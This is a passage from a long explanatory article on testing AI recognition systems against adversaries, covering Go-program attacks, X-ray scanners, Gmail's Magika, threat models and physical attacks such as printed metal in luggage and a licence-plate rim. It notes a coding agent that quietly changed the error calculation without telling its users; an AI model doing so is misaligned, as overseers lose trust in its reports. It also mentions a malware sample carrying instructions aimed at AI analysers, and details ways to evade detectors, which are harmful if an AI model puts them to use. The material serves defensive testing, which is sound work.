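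The defences did make attacks harder. The fresh adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders to resist them, so a similar programme can expect to spend most of its money on the attacking side. The hardened program also lost some ordinary skill, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games.

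It is unclear how well today's Go programs would withstand attacks. According to KataGo's training log, the project released its first transformer networks in July 2026 and soon began using them to generate training games. The developers report there that these networks are stronger and more efficient than earlier ones, but do not mention attacks. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and later adversarial tests of KataGo are hard to find. Their own transformer was also defeated, which is a reason not to assume that the change of network solved the problem, although they say a much deeper transformer might.

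Nobody knew about KataGo's weaknesses because nobody had searched for them, but this does not explain why it had them. After researchers found weaknesses and the developers patched them, new searches kept finding more. The experiments do not show that narrowness caused the weaknesses, since KataGo was equally narrow throughout. Wang and colleagues also point out that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates against KataGo cannot be used to estimate how often an attack on a luggage scanner would succeed.

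### Whether broader models do better

Models with broad training don't seem to resist attack much better than narrow ones, as they should if narrow design were the main cause. CLIP's overly broad categories are one sign of this. Tseng and colleagues also list large language models, which are among the most general current AI systems, among those that "fail catastrophically" on adversarial inputs. Neither example is a direct comparison of a narrow and a broad model on the same task.

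X-ray screening would be a good place for such a comparison, because researchers there are moving towards vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. An ordinary detector can report only a fixed list of categories. *STING-BEE* (Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) argues that a detector trained on handguns may miss a rifle because of its shape, or a 3D-printed gun because it shows up in unusual colours. The paper's model, also called STING-BEE, can describe a bag, answer questions about it and mark where a threat is.

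General training alone did not give models this ability. Velayudhan and colleagues show two scans, one with a blade and one with a 3D-printed gun, in which GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro found no threat. Another general model, LLaVA-NeXT, mistook the bag scans for medical scans. Two examples from older models prove little about current ones, but they show that broad knowledge is not automatically useful with an unfamiliar sensor.

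Velayudhan and colleagues therefore spent about 3,100 hours packing, scanning and labelling bags, and produced 46,642 captioned images. They varied the position and angle of each threat and hid it behind more and more clutter, in ways meant to resemble smuggling. For *OneFocus*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026) assembled 52,124 captioned images covering 28 kinds of item, from folding knives to fireworks. To get more examples of heavily hidden items, they generated 3,000 images by combining scans of single items with scans of harmless luggage. X-rays weaken as they pass through each object, so the method adds the item's absorption to the luggage's at every point instead of blending the two pictures.

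Both projects test harder cases than a random sample of luggage would contain. Wen and colleagues include questions with deceptive wrong answers to see whether a model rejects them. But both are still held-out tests with fixed cases. Nobody chose the hiding places based on what the finished model had missed, and neither paper lists adversarial testing among its main contributions. The method for generating images could support it, since a program could try thousands of placements and keep the ones the model misses. Someone would then have to pack those bags and scan them to check that the model also misses the items in real scans.

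The newer design may even give attackers extra openings. STING-BEE processes images with a network that comes from CLIP, which anyone can download. An attacker without access to the scanner could prepare a transfer attack on the public network, though STING-BEE's additional X-ray training might make it fail. A model that accepts written questions also has a second input, whose wording can affect the answer. Broader models may well be better at recognising new types of weapon, and the case for using them in screening so far rests on that rather than on evidence that they are harder to fool on purpose.

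### What narrowness costs and what it saves

Narrow systems tend to have features that make a successful attack more damaging. Many rely on one sensor, so an attacker has to defeat only one measurement. A shape that hides a pistol in an X-ray image would not hide it from an officer who opens the bag. A second model that examines the same X-ray image adds less protection than a second sensor, because both models may have learned the same faint patterns.

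A narrow system also lacks context that could contradict its answer. Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could never reliably do substantially better by taking over for a few decisions. None of the defended Go programs met this standard. Even an amateur can see that the ring is in danger and capture the stones inside. An officer at a checkpoint can correct a scanner in this way only by looking at images it has passed as harmless, not just those that set off an alarm.

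A system that can only answer "threat" or "no threat" can't refer a doubtful bag to an officer. Developers can add that option, but it works only if the model has low confidence on inputs designed to fool it. The Go program KataGo and the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked were both highly confident when they were wrong.

Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Suppose a smuggler finds a way to pack a bag that gets it past one scanner, and 49 other checkpoints run the same model. Apart from differences in how bags tip on the belt, the packing would work at all of them. If every checkpoint had a separately developed model, it might work at only a few. The cyclic adversary won 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo but, without further training, only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. At a rate of 6%, the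 packing would work at about three of the other 49 checkpoints, and the smuggler wouldn't know which.

But variety protects less well against an attacker who understands why an attack works. Human players have used the cyclic strategy to beat both of those programs, as well as Sai and Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public. Identical copies also help the defender, who can develop one fix and install it everywhere.

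A narrow system need not have any of these features. An airport can buy narrow X-ray models from several suppliers, combine them with other sensors and let them refer cases to staff. A broad model can have the same problems if the airport installs it everywhere, with a single camera and no human check.

There is also a good case that narrowness makes a system easier to defend and test. Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be a favourable setting for defence for this reason. The rules limit what an attacker can do on each turn, everyone agrees on what counts as losing, and the cyclic attack is clear enough that people can easily teach beginners to stop it. In testing, a program can mark each answer from a detector with 20 possible labels as right or wrong, whereas someone testing a vision-language model also has to vary the questions and judge free-form replies.

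A precisely defined task can make an attack much easier to stop. The rules of Go define exactly when a pass is harmless, so Wang and colleagues could write a rule that ended the passing attack completely, with hardly any effect on KataGo's strength. They had no such rule for the attack that used rings of stones. Even a narrow task can have far too many cases to check individually. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. A baggage scanner's task is less well defined, since no fixed rules limit what a passenger might pack next to a pistol.

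## Deciding which attackers to test against

Testers cannot try everything an attacker might do to a baggage scanner, so they have to choose which attackers to imitate, and this choice can decide the result. Djilani and colleagues' hardened image classifier, for example, held up much better against attacks made without access to its parameters than against attacks that used them. A robustness figure is therefore of little use unless the tester also describes the attacker it was measured against.

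### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a written description of the attacker. For a smuggler facing a baggage scanner, it would cover six things:

- Goal: to get a pistol onto an aircraft. Fooling the scanner is only a means to this, and a smuggler who can bribe an officer doesn't need to.
- Knowledge: what the smuggler knows about the scanner, such as who made it and what data its model learned from.
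- Access: whether the smuggler can run a copy of the model, can send it images and see the answers, or can only watch bags go through.
- Number of attempts: perhaps a million on a copy at home, but only one at the checkpoint.
- Budget: money, computing, time and skilled help.
- Limits on changes: the pistol must still fire, and the bag must not look odd enough for an officer to open it.

The entries have to describe each attacker specifically enough that a tester knows what to build and when to stop. For example, a tester can work from "someone who has bought the same scanner second-hand, can spend $10,000 and three months, and will send one bag", but not from "a sophisticated attacker".

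An attacker's access to a system and number of attempts depend on how the developer supplies it. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers who beat the Go program KataGo, told Dark Reading that his team assumed an attacker could train against a fixed program for millions of steps (*Adversarial AI Attacks Highlight Fundamental Security Issues*). He considered that reasonable for software on the attacker's own machine. A company running an online service might notice the abuse and ban the attacker, so the same program needs a different threat model when it is offered only online.

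*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that a threat model should describe an attack on the whole system, because real attackers want more than a wrong answer from one model. The tester therefore also needs to know where each model sits in the system.

### Tracing a decision back to the models behind it

One way to decide which attackers to test against is to start from the final security decision, such as whether an email attachment reaches its recipient, and work backwards. The tester lists every model, rule and person whose output can change that decision. For each, the tester notes who can influence its input, what happens if it makes a mistake, and whether a later step would catch the mistake.

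This can turn up models that nobody thinks of as security products. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied one in Gmail, which checks attachments in three stages:

1. A fast scanner looks for signs of known malware.
2. If it finds none, file-type detectors work out what kind of file it is.
3. A scanner that specialises in that kind of file examines it more closely.

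One of the detectors in the second stage is Magika, a neural network that Google developed to recognise 113 file types. It reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Magika only identifies the file type, which Gmail uses to choose the scanner that checks the file for malware. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that is poor at detecting malicious PDFs. An attacker can then get past Gmail's PDF scanner without having to fool it.

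Gmail's developers had a good reason to use Magika. According to Google, it improved file-type identification by 12% over the previous rules, and 11% more files reached specialised scanners for malicious documents. But its creators had said that they didn't design it to resist attack, and had invited people to send them adversarial examples. A tester who listed only Gmail's malware scanners would have missed Magika, even though it affects which files reach them.

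### The attack on Gmail's file-type model

Google had published Magika's parameters, and Nasr and colleagues confirmed with test files that Gmail's version behaved in the same way. Anyone could therefore download a working copy of one part of Gmail's defences. This made white-box access a realistic assumption here, though it often sounds like an unrealistic one.

The researchers used gradients to find the bytes that mattered most to Magika's answer. They first ignored whether the altered files would still work, and tested 1,130 files, ten of each type. Changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time. They then changed only bytes that can change without affecting how a file works, and tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word and ZIP. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika on 90% of these files, and changing more fooled it on all of them.

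These small numbers show how fragile the model was, but real attackers aren't limited to them. An altered photograph has to look right to a person, whereas malware only has to run, so its author can change thousands of bytes if that helps.

The 90% figure also covers only Magika. To test the whole of Gmail, the researchers sent a malicious PDF to their own account, with the Gmail team's permission, and it arrived. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs did not recognise. Gmail also blocks or reroutes many attachments because of their names, so they sent the file without its usual extension, which means some recipients' computers might not be able to open it. The malicious files in this demonstration are the only ones they confirmed still worked after the changes. The experiment proves that a malicious file could get through, but the researchers give no success rate for the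 full system, so it doesn't show how often real malware could do the same.

### The defence that Google deployed

The simplest defence is to publish one model and use another. Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika with a new random seed, which changes the random choices made during training, and tried attacks prepared on one version against another. Attacks that changed 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the real model. But Magika's design and training code are public, so attackers can train several substitutes and search for changes that fool all of them. With enough substitutes, this worked nearly as well as having the real model.

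Other defences had similar problems. When the researchers secretly changed which parts of a file the model read, an attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitute models could still succeed more than 90% of the time. Adversarial training helped until the attacker changed more bytes than the model had trained against, and then almost every attack worked. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files, where even a small drop affects millions of Gmail users. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed 10 bytes, and to below 90% when they changed 15.

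The defence that Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally runs for ten or more rounds. After one round, enough of the original pattern survives for a model trained on scrambled files to recognise their types. More rounds hide the pattern better but make the model much less accurate. Attackers who don't have the key can't train a substitute model on files scrambled the same way.

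The researchers tested this defence against a well-resourced attacker who trained 512 substitute models, each with a different key. Changing 50 bytes fooled the protected model about 20% of the time, though the researchers suspect some of these successes were ordinary mistakes by the model. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

The protection fails against someone who has the key and the model's parameters, and may fail against someone who can query the live system many times. Changing a very large number of bytes, even at random, can also defeat it. Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to attack that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences, not to make it impossible to fool. The threat model for the new version should also include anyone inside Google who can read the key.

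### Whether real attackers go to this trouble

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that very few cases are known in which someone used gradients to harm a real product. Apruzzese and colleagues think this is because simpler tricks work. At a research seminar in 2022, several participants from industry said, "Real attackers guess." Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found none caused by adversarial examples.

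They also obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the model could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, most of them unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined 100 of these pages for signs of deliberate evasion and found techniques that don't require computing gradients. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces their counts: 25 pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping and 13 had no visible logo.

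This is useful evidence about common attacks but weak evidence that gradient attacks don't happen. The researchers inferred the tricks from the pages' appearance, and some of the logos may have been blurry through carelessness. The sample also included only pages the model was uncertain about. Gradient attacks often produce confident mistakes, as they did with Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, so pages made that way might never have entered the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues said in their conference slides that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

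Competition results are consistent with the evidence from the phishing pages. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Counting queries, as researchers often do, therefore leaves out much of the time and effort an attack takes. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. In a contest run by the security firm Adversa, all but one of the entrants either blended two images or placed a small image inside a larger one, according to Dark Reading.

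Gradients are also less useful against many real systems because those systems have several layers of defense. Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, combines learned models with other checks, and its first layers are meant to stop attacks that make many attempts. It responds with a delay, so spammers struggle to learn which change worked. A gradient attack helps with only one of the layers they have to get past.

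Phishing pages must also fool a person. In the 2024 study of phishing pages, participants recognised at least 83% of the pages where researchers had added typos, but only 27% of those where the change was an extra image at the bottom of a long page, which people had to scroll to see.

Gmail was different because the model was public and nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment. So the two sides disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. A sensible tester tries the simple tricks first, because almost any attacker can use them, and adds gradient attacks wherever an attacker could get the model or train a good substitute.

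### What recorded incidents show

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *ATLAS* (2026). The July 2026 release contains 68 case studies, but MITRE labels only 18 of them as incidents. The other 50 are exercises, mostly by researchers and security companies. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed earlier cases from the catalogue and objected that academics had carried out some of the "real-world" attacks without malice, and that it was unclear who else would want to.

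In five of the 18 incidents, someone tried to get past a model that checks faces, web pages or files by changing what it was shown. In the phishing case, according to MITRE, the altered logos fooled the part of the system that compares pages visually, but other parts caught the pages. In another, a malware prototype contained written instructions meant to mislead AI models that analyze malware, but they did not work on the models that the security firm Check Point tried. The other three involve identity checks that compare faces. None of the five descriptions mentions gradients.

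The largest of these was in Shanghai. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* cites local prosecutors and a Xinhua newspaper. Two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, bought personal data and high-quality photographs on the black market. They turned the photographs into videos of faces nodding and blinking, then used a modified phone to send the videos to a government tax platform in place of live pictures. The platform accepted them, and a shell company issued fake invoices.

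The pair's profit is unclear. MITRE's catalogue entry says they collected $77 million, and a MITRE (2023) fact sheet describes "losses of over $77 million". Prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), but an invoice's value is not the same as what the forger earns from it.

A man in California filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in 2020 and 2021 and received at least $3.4 million, according to MITRE, which cites the US Justice Department. He made fake driving licences with stolen personal details and photographs of himself in wigs. When the identity-checking company ID.me asked for a selfie, he wore the same wig as in the licence photograph. A court later sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

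The systems failed because they accepted a forged licence in California and videos that did not come from a camera in Shanghai. The face matching did not have to make a mistake in either case, since the man in California really was the person in the photograph and the videos in Shanghai showed the right faces. Making the face models more resistant to small pixel changes would not have prevented either fraud, so a threat model limited to those changes would have missed both.

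The third identity case concerns ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals that creates fake identity documents and matching videos for opening accounts.

A military example is harder to assess. In 2023, Russia began covering bombers at Engels air base with tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles. Moore said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane. She gave no figures and did not discuss a particular missile. Some of the missiles compare images of the target with stored images, which doesn't necessarily require a model trained on examples. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* calls it "anyone's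 guess" whether the tyres stop missiles.

Moore's main point was that an adversary may adapt faster than a model can be retrained. If it takes six months to retrain a model to recognise planes with tyres on their wings, the other side can put something else there the next day. A threat model should therefore record how quickly each side can respond.

Incident catalogues probably miss many attacks. Based on his conversations with engineers, Andrew Lohn of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, believes that criminals or hostile states have already attacked commercial AI systems. "People are very reluctant to talk about when they've been attacked," he said. Victims may also never notice a successful attack. Testers can use the recorded incidents as a minimum list of attacks to try, but they can't tell from them how common each kind of attack is.

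### What an attack costs

A simple calculation helps explain when attackers will guess and when they will prepare. Suppose an attempt costs c, a cheap trick works with probability p, and a carefully prepared attack works with the higher probability q. Preparing that attack costs F, once. An attacker who wants k successes pays about kc/p by guessing, or F + kc/q with preparation. Preparation is cheaper when

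kc(1/p − 1/q) > F.

For example, suppose a simple trick works 5% of the time, a prepared attack works 90% of the time, and preparation costs $20,000. If each attempt costs $10, preparation pays off after 106 successes. If each attempt costs 10 cents, it pays off only after more than 10,000. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues' argument in the case of phishing, where attempts are cheap. Their argument applies less well to an airport, where a failed attempt can mean prison and attackers therefore have much more reason to prepare.

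AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, mainly lower F, the cost of preparation. If they cut it from $20,000 to $1,000 in the example, the attack pays off after six successes instead of 106. They don't make arrest less likely. They also can't supply a secret model's parameters, but they can help the attacker build a substitute model.

There is some evidence that this is happening. Coding agents have built an attack on licence-plate readers and broken published defences, as later sections discuss. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure was added to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. But that was a break-in to computer systems, and none of the 18 incident records in the ATLAS catalogue describes a coding agent preparing an attack on a recognition model.

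Criminals can also prepare less by buying a finished tool such as ProKYC. Andrew Newell of iProov told SecurityBrief US that attacks on identity checks had grown rapidly, largely because of generative AI and cheap tools. iProov sells protection against such attacks, so independent figures would be more convincing. Even so, testers should no longer rule out an attack just because it once needed an expert programmer.

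### A station camera and a network monitor

The two examples below are hypothetical. In the first, a railway station has a camera that compares passing faces with a watchlist, and the attacker is a wanted person who needs to catch a train. In the second, a company has an anomaly detector that monitors its computer network, and the attacker is a criminal group that has broken into one of the company's computers and wants to send stolen files out.

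| | Station camera | Network monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pass the camera without being stopped | Send the files out before anyone intervenes |
| Knowledge | Where the camera is, and perhaps who made it | Published research on similar monitors, and whatever the group can observe from one computer |
| Access | A public face-recognition model to practise on, but no view of the camera's scores | A substitute trained on public traffic data, but no view of the monitor's scores |
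| Attempts | Unlimited at home, one at the station | Unlimited on the substitute, then many small transfers until someone investigates |
| Budget | A few hundred dollars and a coding agent | Several programmers for a few months |
| Limits on changes | Ordinary-looking clothes, glasses or make-up that work as distance, angle and light change | Traffic that still follows network rules and carries the files |
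| Decision affected | Whether an officer stops the person | Whether an analyst investigates or software cuts the connection |

The station's tester should prepare disguises on substitute models, then have people wear them past the real camera many times. The main measure is how often they get through without an officer stopping them. Changing pixels in stored photographs would be a quick first check, but an attacker at the station could do that only by tampering with the video feed. If attackers can tamper with the feed, the Shanghai fraud is the better guide, and the tester needs a second threat model.

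Some researchers consider gradient attacks on the network monitor unrealistic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders have neither the gradients nor a way to query the monitor. The measurements the monitor uses are also closely linked, so an attacker can't change one without affecting others. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, especially for monitors whose models keep changing. The tester should therefore begin with simple changes to traffic that require no knowledge of the model.

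Substitute models are also worth testing. In one of the ATLAS exercises, a team from the security company Palo Alto Networks followed a published design to train a malware traffic detector on about 60 million examples, and it caught roughly 99% of malicious traffic. The team then altered malicious traffic until the model classified it as harmless with more than 80% confidence. But the team could query the model after each change, which the criminal group in the table can't do with the company's monitor. If the group gained that ability by breaking into the computer that stores the monitor's alarms, the tester would have to change the access row and run the test again.

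## Testing image recognition in cameras, scanners and face checks

A smuggler at an airport or a wanted person at a railway station can change only what is in front of the sensor. They don't fully control the angle, distance or light in which it is recorded, and many attacks that work on stored images fail under these conditions. A physical test measures how much of an attack's effect remains after someone makes the object used in the attack and a real sensor records it.

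### The steps of a physical test

Simulated attempts cost almost nothing, so the tester starts on a computer and makes only the most promising objects.

1. Get a digital copy of the model. Use the real one if the attacker in the threat model could obtain it. Otherwise, train or download a substitute.
2. Attack the copy in simulation, varying the angle, distance, lighting and position of the object.
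3. Make the object with the money, tools and materials that the threat model allows.
4. Record each scene three times with the real sensor: unaltered, with a plain object of the same size and material, and with the adversarial object in the same place.
5. Repeat this over a grid of angles, distances and light levels, and count every attempt.
6. Note what the whole system decides, such as whether a gate opens, as well as what the model outputs.

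In step 2, the attacker needs one object that works in many views. Let p be the object's pattern or shape, t a random view of the scene, and t(x, p) the resulting image. The attacker looks for the p that maximises

E[L(f(t(x, p)), y)],

where the average covers all the views. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. In the adversarial loss that Mądry and colleagues used, the attacker could choose a new change for every image. Here a single choice has to serve for all of them, which is harder. A pattern that relies on a few exact pixels scores badly, because those pixels move whenever the camera does.

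Testing an attack in simulation helps only if the simulation resembles the real scene. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing* (2025) simulates how shirts, trousers and hats move on a walking person, seen from several angles in changing light, and uses only colours that a printer can reproduce. Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) also simulated printing and scanning, which made their attack on a licence-plate detector more successful. In Two Six Technologies' *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, a researcher describes two failed attempts, including one to hide a person from a detector with squares of coloured duct tape. Bending, shadows and camera angles made the real scene differ from the simulated one.

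The plain object in step 4 shows how much of the effect comes from the adversarial design. Suppose a camera detects 95 of 100 people in ordinary clothes, 80 in a plain grey poncho and 60 in a poncho with an adversarial pattern. The patterned poncho hides 35 more people than ordinary clothes do, but only 20 of those are due to the pattern. All 35 missed detections matter to the operator, because an intruder could benefit from any of them. The developer also needs to know how many are due to the pattern, because training the model to resist patterns won't help it detect people hidden by a plain poncho.

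Published tests often leave out this control or cover few conditions. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reports advice to test with people of different heights, weights and body shapes, including people with mobility aids, in several real locations. *APRICOT*, by Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, was one early attempt at realistic variety. It collected more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken at different distances and angles and in different light.

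### Printed metal in a luggage scanner

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran the closest published experiment to the baggage-scanner thought experiment. In *X-Adv*, they printed small metal objects that, when placed near a knife or a pair of scissors in a case, made detectors misread the X-ray image.

Patterns that work on cameras are useless here, because X-rays pass through paint. The brightness of each point in the image depends on what the rays went through. If rays of intensity I₀ enter a material of thickness d, the intensity that comes out is

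I = I₀e^(−μd),

where μ depends on the material. Liu and colleagues therefore had to attack with shape and thickness. They scanned iron, aluminium and plastic in 36 known thicknesses and fitted a curve that predicts the colour each would have in the image. With this simulated scanner, they could compute how a small change to an object's shape would affect a detector's answer, and follow the gradient as in any other white-box attack. A second program learned where to put the objects around the prohibited item without covering it. The four objects together took up about 2% of the image.

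Liu and colleagues measured the effect with mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for detectors. A detector draws boxes on an image and gives each a label and a confidence. They counted a box as correct if it had the right label and overlapped well enough with the item's true position. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real items that the detector finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision combines precision and recall over all confidence levels.

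For example, suppose a test contains two knives and the detector draws three boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the first and third boxes are correct and the second is wrong. Precision is 100% when the detector finds the first knife and 67% when it finds the second, because two of the three boxes are correct by then. The average precision for knives is the mean of these, about 83%. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for knives, scissors and every other category.

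For the physical test, Liu and colleagues printed 16 objects in iron, packed them with laptops, headphones and other belongings, and made 80 scans with a commercial scanner of a type common in stations and airports. They had designed the objects using one copy of DOAM, a detector built for X-ray images, and tested them on detectors trained on different data. The table shows the mAP of two of these detectors.

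| Objects in the case | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 91.35% | 95.35% |
| Best placement found | 33.16% | 24.67% |
| Shifted slightly and turned by up to 30° | 50.97% | 57.38% |
| Placed at random | 76.17% | 75.57% |

A smuggler can choose the best placement at home, but the bag then tips on the belt and its contents slide, so the third row is probably a better guide than the second. At the best placement, the attack cut DOAM's average precision from 83% to 3% for utility knives, but only from 84% to 66% for scissors.

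The attack behind these figures aimed for any wrong label, so it counted as a success when the detector labelled a folding knife as scissors, even though an officer would still open the bag. The figures therefore don't show what share of knives got through. In simulation, Liu and colleagues also tried making the detector treat the item as background, which is what a smuggler wants. This attack lowered DOAM's mAP, the standard score, to 38.82%, compared with 23.05% for the original attack, but it was more dangerous because the detector missed 1,632 items instead of 1,274. A tester should count missed items at the confidence level that sets off the checkpoint's alarm.

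The physical test also lacked plain iron objects for comparison. In simulation, four ordinary objects lowered DOAM's mAP from 74.02% to 67.79%, and the optimised ones lowered it to 23.05%, so most of the effect came from their design and placement. Extra metal alone therefore can't explain the results for the best placement. But DOAM lost only 15 points with random placement in the physical test, and some of that loss may have come from the extra metal in the case.

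Liu and colleagues did include another kind of careful comparison in their published dataset. They packed 210 cases and scanned each one with zero, one, two, three and four of the printed objects. DOAM's mAP fell with each added object, from 91.74% to 72.98%, 50.10%, 30.83% and 27.50%. Since the prohibited item and its surroundings stayed the same, differences in packing can't account for the decline. A tester can copy this design by adding scans with plain objects.

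Liu and colleagues used a commercial scanner but trained their own detectors, because manufacturers keep their detection software secret. They reported their results to two X-ray screening companies and one airport user, and pointed out that a smuggler would still have to get past human inspectors. The more recent X-ray projects STING-BEE and OneFocus tested detectors on well-hidden items, but not on objects optimised to fool them. Published tests of printed objects against a manufacturer's own software are hard to find. An airport already has the software, so it could run such a test and learn much more than it could from Liu and colleagues' results.

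### A licence-plate attack built by coding agents

A licence-plate reader usually has two models, one that finds the plate in the image and one that reads its characters. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, attacked both with SPAR, a printed rim that surrounds the plate without covering any of it. The attack cost less than $100.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy took 300 photographs of one car and used 240 to design the rim. ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet wrote all the code from general instructions. They also suggested the two techniques that mattered most, which were warping the simulated rim to match the camera's perspective in each photograph and penalising abrupt colour changes between neighbouring points, which print poorly. When the researchers left out the perspective step, the number of plates the system read correctly in digital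 tests roughly doubled. Leaving out the penalty had nearly the same effect.

Both techniques were already well known, so the agents did not invent a new kind of attack. They saved people the work of finding, combining and programming them. One of the agents also changed how the program calculated its error without telling the people using it. Testers who use coding agents should therefore check what the code measures before they trust a result.

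Kalidasu and Ganapathy then fixed the rim to the car and photographed it from a grid of positions up to 50 feet away and 20 feet to either side. They repeated this in full sun, at dusk, under dim street lights and at night with a flash, and used a drone to test higher viewpoints. The target was fast-alpr, an open-source license plate reader.

In full sun, the rim reduced the number of correct readings by 60%, so a system that normally read 80 plates out of 100 correctly would read only 32. The reduction was 49.2% over all the physical tests, and 72.5% when the researchers inserted the rim digitally into photographs. They also designed a second rim to make the system read a particular false plate number, which differed from the real one in two characters. Such a misreading could lead the police to fine or visit another driver. The second rim worked 13.8% of the time overall and 17.8% at dusk.

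With a flash at night, however, the first rim raised the number of correct readings by 35%. The plate reflected the flash and stood out clearly, while the rim stayed dark. Kalidasu and Ganapathy had designed the rim to make the detector draw a box around all of it, and they think this helped the system find the plate. They suggest that reflective material might fix the problem, but did not try it. They would have missed the problem if they had tested only in daylight.

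The researchers tested one car, one plate and one plate reader whose parameters they had. They chose not to test commercial systems, to avoid enabling real harm, and left infrared cameras to later work. They compared the patterned rim only with no rim, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of any large printed border. The results give operators who use a public model good reason to run a similar test, but they don't show that the same rim would work on a commercial camera.

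### Adversarial clothing and a wrapped car

The noRecognition project has run far more trials, but its real-world evidence is weaker. Bill Swearingen, a security researcher in Kansas City, wanted to make clothing patterns that stop surveillance software from recognising people. His program generates a pattern, tests it on detection models and adjusts it if they still recognise the person or object underneath. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen had run about 31 million tests and found patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source models he tried.

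This does not mean that any one pattern defeats all 11. Swearingen said in Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that beating a single model was "a solved problem" for him, and that he was still looking for one pattern that works on many. That goal is harder and more useful, because someone walking through a city passes cameras that use different models and usually can't tell which is which.

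hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a hobbyist's account of the project, says that patterned garments went undetected in 148 of 240 simulated trials against a model taken from a commercial camera. It also describes a sensible control. The project runs the same trials with solid black garments that cover the same area, and credits a pattern only with the difference. But the account gives no score for the black garments, so the 148 trials may include some in which any garment would have worked. Swearingen also keeps his best patterns off the internet to stop camera companies from training on them. That makes sense for his purpose, but means that outsiders can't check them.

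In August 2026, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate readers to police forces and businesses. "We proved it was effective," he said afterwards. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) gives a more mixed account of the video. The camera detected the unwrapped car with more than 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, it doesn't save a photograph if its confidence is below 75%. The camera still detected the car with the pattern on its body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them.

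The test did not include a car with a plain wrap over its body and windows. Windows help make a car recognizable, so covering them may have mattered more than the pattern. The test shows that this camera can miss a heavily altered car, which its operator may want to know, but it is poor evidence that 31 million simulated trials produced a pattern that works on the street.

Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes standing before a camera whose software had drawn a box around him and labelled him "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held up a shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert and came back when he took it away. The shirt may have worked simply by hiding much of his body, so a tester would repeat the demonstration with an ordinary shirt, and then have several people wear each shirt in turn while walking past the camera.

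### Why commercial traffic-sign systems often resist published attacks

Traffic-sign recognition provides some of the best evidence on how well attacks from research papers work against commercial products. Researchers had repeatedly fooled their own models with stickers and printed patches, hiding real signs or making the models detect signs that weren't there. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a 2025 paper for the NDSS security conference, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tried such attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular systems, but they did not carry over reliably to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than the earlier papers suggested.

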